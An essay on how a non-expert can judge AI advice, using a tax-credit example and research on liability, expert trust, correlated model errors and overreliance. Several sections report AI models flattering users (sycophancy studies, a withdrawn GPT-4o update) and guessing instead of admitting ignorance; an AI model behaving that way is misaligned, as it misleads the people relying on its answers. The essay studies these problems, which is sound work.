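European law is about to make some developers liable without proof of carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) adds that the directive treats software as a product, even when people use it online, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. This should help claimants, who could hardly show by themselves what had gone wrong inside an opaque model.

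But the directive won't help with most bad advice. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. ActuIA stresses that the directive doesn't cover money lost because of an AI agent. Companies can't claim under it, so the director's employer would get nothing even if the factory were in Germany.

The directive also excludes information, so even a claim for physical injury is uncertain. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for joint pain. The column mistakenly said to leave it on for two to five hours, rather than minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court decided that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot made the same mistake, its developer could argue that the advice was only information. The injured person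 could reply that the software had malfunctioned, because a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers. The second argument seems stronger, but no court has yet been able to apply the new rules.

National governments are preparing at different speeds. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October 2026 and extended the duty to disclose evidence so that it also covers third parties such as suppliers. Spain was still at an early stage that month, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain's Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software on 8 October, but doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

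Italy has gone further. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree in force since 30 September 2026 that gives people harmed by AI systems a presumption of causation, which the defendant can rebut, and lets them claim directly against a liability insurer. The EU might also revisit the subject. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal on AI liability. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported on 26 October that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back.

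### Audits, certificates and guarantees

American policymakers have put more effort into examining developers than into compensating people for wrong answers. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Such measures may reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and a company that keeps careful records may also make fewer ordinary mistakes. But an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed every safety procedure without checking whether its model answered questions about the research credit correctly.

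Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 deal with who checks AI systems. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the rules auditors work under can matter a great deal, but enrolment would not settle what they test. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and developers could then have used the certificate as a defence when sued over an injury or property damage. The Delaware law firm's good procedures similarly spared it a fine, but they still left the partner to answer for the brief, so the result under SB 813 would have been worse for the injured person.

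Auditors could instead examine the system's answers, for example by having specialists judge its replies to 1,000 real questions about tax credits, and publish the error rate. The director would learn much more from this than from a certificate about safety procedures, though she still couldn't know whether the answer she received was wrong.

A developer could promise to pay when an answer was wrong. Suppose that 10% of a system's answers about the research tax credit are wrong, that the tax authority catches 5% of the wrong ones, and that each one caught costs the customer $60,000. The promise would cost the developer an average of $300 per answer. If only 1% of the answers were wrong, it would cost $30. A developer with a more accurate system could therefore offer the same guarantee at a lower price, and customers could infer something about accuracy from that price. The price would have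 to be higher, though, if people mostly used the guarantee for doubtful claims.

Tax software already comes with a limited guarantee of this kind. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, promises to pay any penalty and interest a customer owes because of a calculation error by the program. It can offer this at little risk because computers rarely get arithmetic wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the redesign counts as research, which is the question the director most needs answered.

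## How a non-expert can tell whom to believe

The finance director can't buy a guarantee that the redesign counts as research, so she has to decide whom to believe. Suppose her tax specialist thinks it qualifies, the outside firm thinks it doesn't, and an AI system agrees with the specialist. The return is due before she could learn enough tax law to settle the question herself.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice in her position can use:

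- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- the opinion of people who are able to judge experts, including formal credentials
- signs that an expert has a bias or an interest in the answer
- the experts' track records

Goldman was partly replying to Hardwig, who had called a layman's trust in an expert blind. The director lacks the specialist's reasons, as Hardwig said, but Goldman thinks she can have her own reasons to believe that one expert has a better case than another. He was considering only human experts, and some of his five kinds of evidence are much weaker when the source is an AI system.

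### Arguments the novice can't follow

A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because much of it consists of claims that only another expert could assess. Goldman suggests watching how two experts debate instead. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also show that an expert has considered the objections before, but Goldman thinks this sign is much weaker, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also reply smoothly.

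Other philosophers are less hopeful. In *Experts*, Grundmann doubts that debating skill deserves much weight, because a quack may perform as well as a real expert. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. This objection is strongest when both sides have rehearsed for an audience. The director can ask her specialist something he hasn't prepared for, such as why last year's redesign didn't qualify, and he may struggle if he is bluffing. That test doesn't work on a language model, because it produces wrong answers as quickly and smoothly as right ones.

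Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive such fluency can be. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

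The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the human debaters because they wrote more. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. An AI system limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate (0.05, where 0 means no relation).

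In another of their experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI system raised about 21 pence more per person, and professional canvassers about seven pence more.

Among people who answered again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That does little to help someone who has to sign a tax return the same week. However, Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI systems to persuade people, mostly about politics, so an ordinary answer to a tax question may be much less persuasive. Their results still suggest that feeling convinced is poor evidence that a source is right when it can make claims faster than the listener can check them.

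### Reasoning on display

Many AI systems also show users some reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this display encourages people to defer for bad reasons. The steps look like a person thinking, so the system seems capable of judgement. People also tend to believe that machines are precise and objective, so its judgement seems better than their own. Lack and colleagues don't claim that looking like a thinker is enough to make people defer. Everyone accepts that other people think, but few would let a stranger calculate their dose of a medicine.

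The steps a model displays, like the reasons it gives on request, may not describe how it reached its answer. Developers use these steps mainly because they make the final answer more accurate. Users often see only a summary of them, which a smaller model may have written. Lack and colleagues mention a study in which some participants, given explanations that conflicted with known medical facts, thought "the model must know something I don't".

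Their paper is a conceptual argument rather than an experiment, and they conclude that developers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. That would deprive the director of something useful, because if the displayed reasoning relies on the wrong date for the redesign, she can catch a mistake that a bare "yes" would have hidden. She can treat the reasons as a list of claims to check, but if she can't check any of them, even an orderly explanation should leave her no more confident than the bare answer would.

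### Who awarded the credentials?

Goldman regards a credential as a form of agreement between experts. A university gives someone a degree when its staff are satisfied that she has mastered the methods and basic facts they accept. A novice who has good evidence that a few people are experts therefore also has some reason to believe the people they trained.

A credential can also go out of date. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS. Levy adds that lasting disputes usually have well-qualified people on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, allied himself with campaigners who cast doubt on established science. So credentials are better for ruling people out than for choosing between those who remain. The director can safely ignore a man with no training in tax, but her specialist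 and the outside firm's partners are all qualified.

AI systems have passed many professional exams, but a pass is weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person. An examiner can test only a sample of a lawyer's work, but people who can answer hard legal questions can usually do simpler things too, such as notice that a contract is missing a page. Nobody can assume this about an AI system. Lack and colleagues call it a "fallacy of composition" to infer from a system's success at a narrow task that it is competent at untested ones. For example, a system that finds pneumonia on chest scans may miss rarer diseases on the same scans.

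Developers also often use one AI model to mark another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. It found that a model used as an examiner gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. The examiner marked a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer itself. It also marked down more accurate models for right answers to questions it would have got wrong. A human examiner who had learned the subject from the same faulty textbook as the candidates would have the same problem.

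### What the adviser stands to gain

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to study drugs that already look promising, so the gap doesn't prove that their money distorted the results. It is still a good reason for caution about company-funded studies, and a reader can find out who paid for a study without knowing any pharmacology.

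But most experts have some stake in the answer. Levy points out that climate sceptics accuse scientists of following the consensus to win grants, and that an outsider can't easily tell whose judgement such pressures distort more. It helps to ask which answer would benefit the expert. If the outside firm works for a percentage of the credit, it gave up its fee by answering no, so its no is stronger evidence than a yes would have been.

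An AI system earns no commission, but its training can bias it towards agreeing with users. Developers adjust their models partly according to how people rate the answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

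In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured this sycophancy in 11 leading models and found that they endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better and trusted them more. Also in 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues disputed three models' answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. In most of these they replaced a wrong answer with a right one, but in about 15% of all cases they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Developers have since replaced the models that both teams tested, so current models' rates may differ.

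A firm that charges a percentage fee has the same bias with every client, and the client can read about the fee in the contract. A sycophantic model's bias depends on what each user seems to want, so two directors with identical factories might get opposite answers.

Suppose that an AI system is right 80% of the time when the director words her question neutrally, and that the redesign has an even chance of qualifying. If she mentions that she hopes for a yes, the system might say yes to 95% of the redesigns that qualify and 60% of those that don't. A yes would then be right only about 61% of the time and a no about 89%, because her hint makes the system more likely to say yes whether or not the redesign qualifies. She therefore learns more from an answer she didn't want, and she can avoid much of the problem by keeping her hopes out of the question.

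### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Even a novice who can't judge an expert's answers when she gives them can use her track record, he argues, because some claims become easy to check later. In 2001 hardly anyone could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone is repeatedly right about such things in advance, she must have some special way of knowing, even if the novice has no idea what it is.

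This works only where non-experts can later find out whether the expert was right. Grundmann says that historians, mathematicians and philosophers don't make predictions of this kind, and that scientists test many other predictions in laboratories, with results that laypeople can't understand. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a driver's brake pads. If the new pads work well, the mechanic is evidently good at fitting them, but the driver still doesn't know whether the old ones needed replacing. The director has the same difficulty with her specialist, because the tax authority has never examined most of the claims he approved.

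A good short record can also be due to luck. If 32 advisers answer five yes/no questions by tossing a coin, on average one will get all five right. Huang shows in *Track Records* that luck can mislead a whole community even when everyone's record is public and accurate. In her computer simulation, scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin repeatedly and also takes account of the opinions of the colleagues who have predicted best so far.

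On average, these scientists ended up less accurate than others who relied only on their own tosses. Some had done well early on by luck, and their colleagues adopted their opinions. Everyone's views then became so similar that it was hard to tell the good scientists from the bad by their later predictions. The group did much better if everyone waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone, but Huang admits that real communities often can't wait so long. Real scientists also share their evidence and arguments, not just their conclusions, which might help them notice a lucky guess. Still, her result is a reason to distrust a reputation that rests on a few early successes.

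### Benchmarks as a track record

Developers and researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The results give a model a far longer public record than any tax adviser has, but that record is reliable only if the answers are marked correctly. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, models try to repair faults in real software, and automatic tests check whether each repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct repairs. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

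Faulty tests lower a model's score and earlier exposure to the problems raises it, so a reader can't tell whether the score is too high or too low. Software is also comparatively easy to mark, whereas a benchmark on whether redesigns count as research would need specialists to supply the answers, and they might disagree.

An accurate score can still mislead people if it doesn't measure what they need to know. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model can complete 50% of the time. In December 2025 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes. For tasks that the model could complete 80% of the time, the figure was only 27 minutes. Newer models can handle longer tasks, but people who read only the 50% figure may still expect too much of them.

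The stricter figure matters most to someone who can't check the result. A programmer can use a system that succeeds half the time because she can test what it produces. If its failures were independent, four attempts would have a 94% chance of including at least one that worked, and she could find it by running her tests. If the director asked for four tax opinions, she couldn't identify the right one that way.

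### Sources that admit they don't know

A novice can manage with a source that is often ignorant if it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Language models frequently guess instead. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that ordinary benchmarks encourage this. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model can only gain by guessing. OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models' results on a test of short factual questions:

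| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By the usual measure, o4-mini did slightly better than the other model. But only about 24% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46% of the other model's. The questions were deliberately hard, so both models would be wrong much less often in everyday use.

AI models that answer more questions correctly aren't always better at declining to answer when they would be wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported in November 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave more correct answers than its rivals on a broad test of knowledge. But of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 88% and declined to answer the rest.

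A source could also help by saying how confident it is, if it is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Training can damage calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the probabilities the model assigned to its answers on a multiple-choice test with how often they were right. The average gap was less than one percentage point after the model's initial training and about seven after the further training that made it more useful to people. The director would need figures like these for her own system, on questions like hers, before relying on its stated confidence.

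A non-expert can at least test an AI system by asking it about a tax case she has made up. If it describes the judgment in detail, she has reason to doubt its other answers. If it replies that it can find no such case, that is only weak evidence that its other answers are reliable, because the test is easy.

### When agreement is evidence

Several sources that agree are more likely to be right, but only if they would not all make the same mistake. Suppose that five judges each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. The majority will be right about 94% of the time. The judges will be unanimous on about 33% of questions, and their unanimous verdicts will be right 99.9% of the time.

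Now suppose there is a 60% chance that all five are repeating a single judgement, which is also right 80% of the time, and a 40% chance that they are independent as before:

| | Always independent | 60% chance of a shared judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94% | 86% |
| Unanimous verdict is right | 99.9% | 84% |

In the second case, a unanimous verdict is less reliable than a divided one. If the judges disagree, they can't all be repeating the same judgement, and the majority is right about 91% of the time. If they all agree, there is an 82% chance that they are all repeating the same judgement. A little disagreement should reassure someone who suspects copying.

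Goldman argues that a second opinion counts as evidence only if the person giving it is more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when he is wrong. A guru's followers add no evidence, because they agree with him either way. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds none if he is equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong.

But a second expert doesn't have to start from scratch. Suppose the director's specialist is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If a reviewer approves 90% of his correct opinions and 30% of his mistaken ones, her approval is three times as likely when he is right, so it raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If she approves 90% of his opinions whether they are correct or mistaken, her approval adds no information, and the director may not be able to tell which kind of reviewer she is.

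### How independent are human experts?

Levy thinks outsiders can't judge whether scientists are independent enough, because much of scientists' dependence on one another is reasonable. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without having tested most of it, and ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have given up on them. Climate sceptics call this kind of dependence groupthink. According to Levy, only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can tell whether such dependence is reasonable or excessive.

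Grundmann is more confident in scientific agreement because, when science works properly, scientists compete, criticise each other and gain by finding mistakes. A layperson may therefore presume that they are independent enough until something shows otherwise. He cites Lysenkoism, the Soviet doctrine about heredity, as science that had stopped being open to rival views. The presumption seems reasonable for a large science with open debate, but it is weaker for three doctors who all follow the same guideline, because a mistake in the guideline would mislead all of them.

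### How independent are AI models?

Language models have more in common than most experts do, because developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers would tempt anyone. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so shared errors may become more common as models improve.

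*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement among models on a legal test. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. Someone seeking legal advice would therefore have done better to ask that model than to poll all 15, but would first have had to find out which model was best.

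Models' forecasts are similar too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. If sources have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation *r*, the average of *n* sources is as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, the average of three models is as accurate as that of about 1.2 independent models, and a thousand models would raise this only to about 1.3.

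The paper cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors typically had a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. The comparison is only rough, because those people were answering other questions and because anyone's forecasts can go wrong together when events surprise everybody.

Using models from different companies may not help much. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared somewhat more errors. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between related and unrelated models when 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The 15 models' errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases. Asking one model the same question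 repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either, because any mistake it tends to make will recur.

In the director's case, the AI system's agreement with her specialist is most useful as evidence if he formed his view without consulting it. He has walked round the factory and spoken to the engineers, so he may notice facts that no model has. But if he consulted the system first, she may have only one independent opinion. Even if he didn't, he and the system may have learned the same mistake from the same textbooks.

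### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

Levy argues more broadly that nobody can apply Goldman's tests properly in a serious dispute without already being an expert. He compares the attempt to "epistemic trespassing", in which experts pronounce on fields that aren't their own. If a virologist is unreliable about the economic costs of a lockdown, a novice choosing between two economists will hardly do better. Levy agrees that people use these tests, but thinks they only extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities respects university credentials, for example, while a climate sceptic respects the credentials of people whom other sceptics admire.

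This argument is persuasive about public controversies in which one side works hard to imitate expertise. It is less convincing about the director's choice, since nobody is campaigning to mislead her about the research credit. Some trust also starts with successes that anyone can see, such as a correctly predicted eclipse or a repaired car. Levy accepts this, but replies that disputes don't usually last when the evidence is so plain.

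Even if he is right, the director can still use her trust in her specialist to judge the AI system. She knows his work and has seen the tax authority test some of it. She could give him 20 past questions that he understands well and ask him to write down his own answers before comparing them with the system's. Otherwise he might simply approve whatever the system had produced. The system's results would then deserve some of the confidence she has in him, but no more, because he would mark any mistakes they shared as correct.

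## Whether people defer in the right places

Suppose the finance director's specialist marks the AI system's answers to 20 past questions and finds that 16 are right. If the director follows the system every time, she can expect to be right about 80% of the time. To do better, she has to recognise some of the wrong answers and reject those.

Appropriate reliance means following a source when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, but people can also do worse by rejecting good advice. Psychologists studied both mistakes with human advisers long before people could consult chatbots.

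### How far people move towards an adviser

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the "judge") answers a question, hears an adviser's answer, and then gives a final one. If the answers are numbers, researchers can measure the adviser's influence by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the director first estimates that the company spent $200,000 on qualifying research. Her specialist says $300,000, and she settles on $230,000. She has moved $30,000 of the $100,000 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored his estimate, 0.5 if she had averaged the two and 1 if she had adopted his.

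People typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, according to a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal that Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) cite in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They lose more accuracy this way when the adviser is an expert. Suppose a person and their adviser make independent errors. If the errors are typically the same size, moving halfway is best and halves the person's average squared error, while moving a third of the way reduces it by 44%. If the adviser's errors are typically half as large, moving 80% of the way is best and reduces the average squared error by 80%, while moving a third of the way reduces it by only 53%.

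The formula doesn't work when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, a small revision can produce a very large value. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes cases where they differed by less than five units and limits the remaining values to between 0 and 1.

### The same advice with a different label

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. They called this algorithm aversion. Four years later, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received a second estimate. The estimate was the same for everyone, but some thought it came from an algorithm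 and others thought it came from other people. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

These findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's had not. Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

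The effect of an AI label has varied in more recent experiments. In 2024, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people identical medical advice, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI system or a doctor using AI. People who thought AI was involved considered the advice less reliable and were less willing to follow it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes another 2024 study, in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI system.

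The differences can also be small when the advice is a forecast. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* estimates that people gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 to advice from a personal AI system or a human expert. The margins of error were wide enough that the true weights might have been equal. When people heard from both AI systems, they still gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast.

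### Advisers who talk back

An AI adviser differs from a human one in what it says as well as in its label. Maier and colleagues asked people how they would divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some people discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. ChatGPT wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers. It endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, while the human advisers did so in 47%.

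People rated the AI system as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. But they planned to donate an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. These differences could be due to chance. Both kinds of adviser suggested about £36 when they named an amount. So people can say they trust one adviser more without being more influenced by it. The experiment couldn't measure whether people relied on advice appropriately, because there was no right amount to give.

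Questions with right answers gave a different result. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer science and reasoning questions, discuss them with an adviser, and then answer again. AI advisers persuaded people to accept their answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The human advisers were other participants, so this shows that AI can be more persuasive than an ordinary person, but not necessarily more than an expert. A record of being right also increased the AI advisers' influence more than the human advisers'.

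### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid to reduce the mental effort of a task, such as a calculator while working through a larger problem.

Three experiments with 1,372 people used seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants with AI could consult a chatbot beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

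In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the problems. People with AI solved 71% of the problems the chatbot got right and 32% of those it got wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without.

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Someone who had already decided on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give that answer counts as having followed it. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Right answers helped more than wrong ones hurt, so people with AI solved about 51% of the problems overall, although the chatbot was right only about half the time. If people had behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, access to it would have helped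 them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

It is also unclear how often people really surrendered. Across the three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, including any in which someone read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Participants were more likely to follow wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test.

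In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the time limit reduced the share of problems solved from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. The difference between the two stayed at about 59 percentage points.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each problem whether they had solved it. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people who received neither money nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% against 88%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But Shaw and Nave introduced the money and feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.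 The participants who received them also solved more problems without AI, 64% against 42%, so some of the improvement may have come from trying harder.

The three experiments show that a confident AI system can lead people to the wrong answer. Because none of them included a human adviser, they can't show that the AI is more misleading than a confident colleague, who might also have persuaded people that the ball costs 10 cents.

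### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether people with AI still admit when they don't know something. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. More advanced models often got all but the hardest question right.

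In the first three experiments and the fourth, participants with AI could choose whether to ask it. In the last one, its answer appeared automatically. The last three experiments also offered some participants 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". The table shows how often people declined to answer:

| Experiment | People | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
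|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the last three experiments, people with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Only experiment 2 measured their confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

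Having money at stake helped a little. In experiments 2 and 3, people with money at stake consulted the AI system on about 4.7 of the six questions, compared with about 5.4 for the others. In all three experiments with money, people with AI also got more answers right. But many still answered when they would have done better to decline. In experiment 2, those with AI and money at stake got about 17% of the questions right and 81% wrong, and so lost an average of about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 8 cents, and someone who always said "I don't know" would have lost nothing.

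Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI system was usually wrong. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what people have reason to expect, and participants could hardly have known that the researchers had chosen questions the system would get wrong. Someone who gets a definite answer about the uniform from a friend who loves films will rarely say "I don't know" either. The fall in right answers is more worrying, because it means some participants gave up right answers they would have reached by themselves.

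Marcoccia and colleagues find this deference striking because people usually move only a third of the way towards advice. However, people in the experiments behind that figure had usually committed themselves to a first estimate, whereas most of Marcoccia's participants probably had no idea what colour the uniform was. A fairer comparison would be with people who received the same wrong answers from a person, but none of the five experiments included a human adviser, so the results can't show that AI is worse than a confident colleague.

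### Doctors with a faulty assistant

Professionals know more about the questions, so they should find it easier to notice mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept automated recommendations despite evidence against them. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower, by about 14 percentage points after adjustment.

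The training evidently didn't protect the doctors completely. But both groups had AI, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done better without it. It also doesn't show whether they would have rejected the same errors from a senior colleague.

A study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong:

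| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures also show how much accuracy people can lose by rejecting good advice. If 28 of 40 suggestions are right, someone who always follows them will be right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would be right only about 62% of the time, because they also gave wrong ratings to a fifth of the mammograms on which the suggestion was right. The very experienced ones would be right about 71% of the time, barely better than if they had accepted every suggestion.

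### When a person makes an AI system less accurate

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. People who outperformed the AI system usually did better still with its help, but when the AI system outperformed people, adding a person usually made the results worse. Combinations also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text, though far fewer experiments tested creating things.

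In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty American doctors worked through written cases, half of them with a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have missed much of its potential benefit. They may have rejected good suggestions, or asked less useful questions than the researchers testing the model did. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which doctors with GPT-4 improved modestly on patient care tasks.

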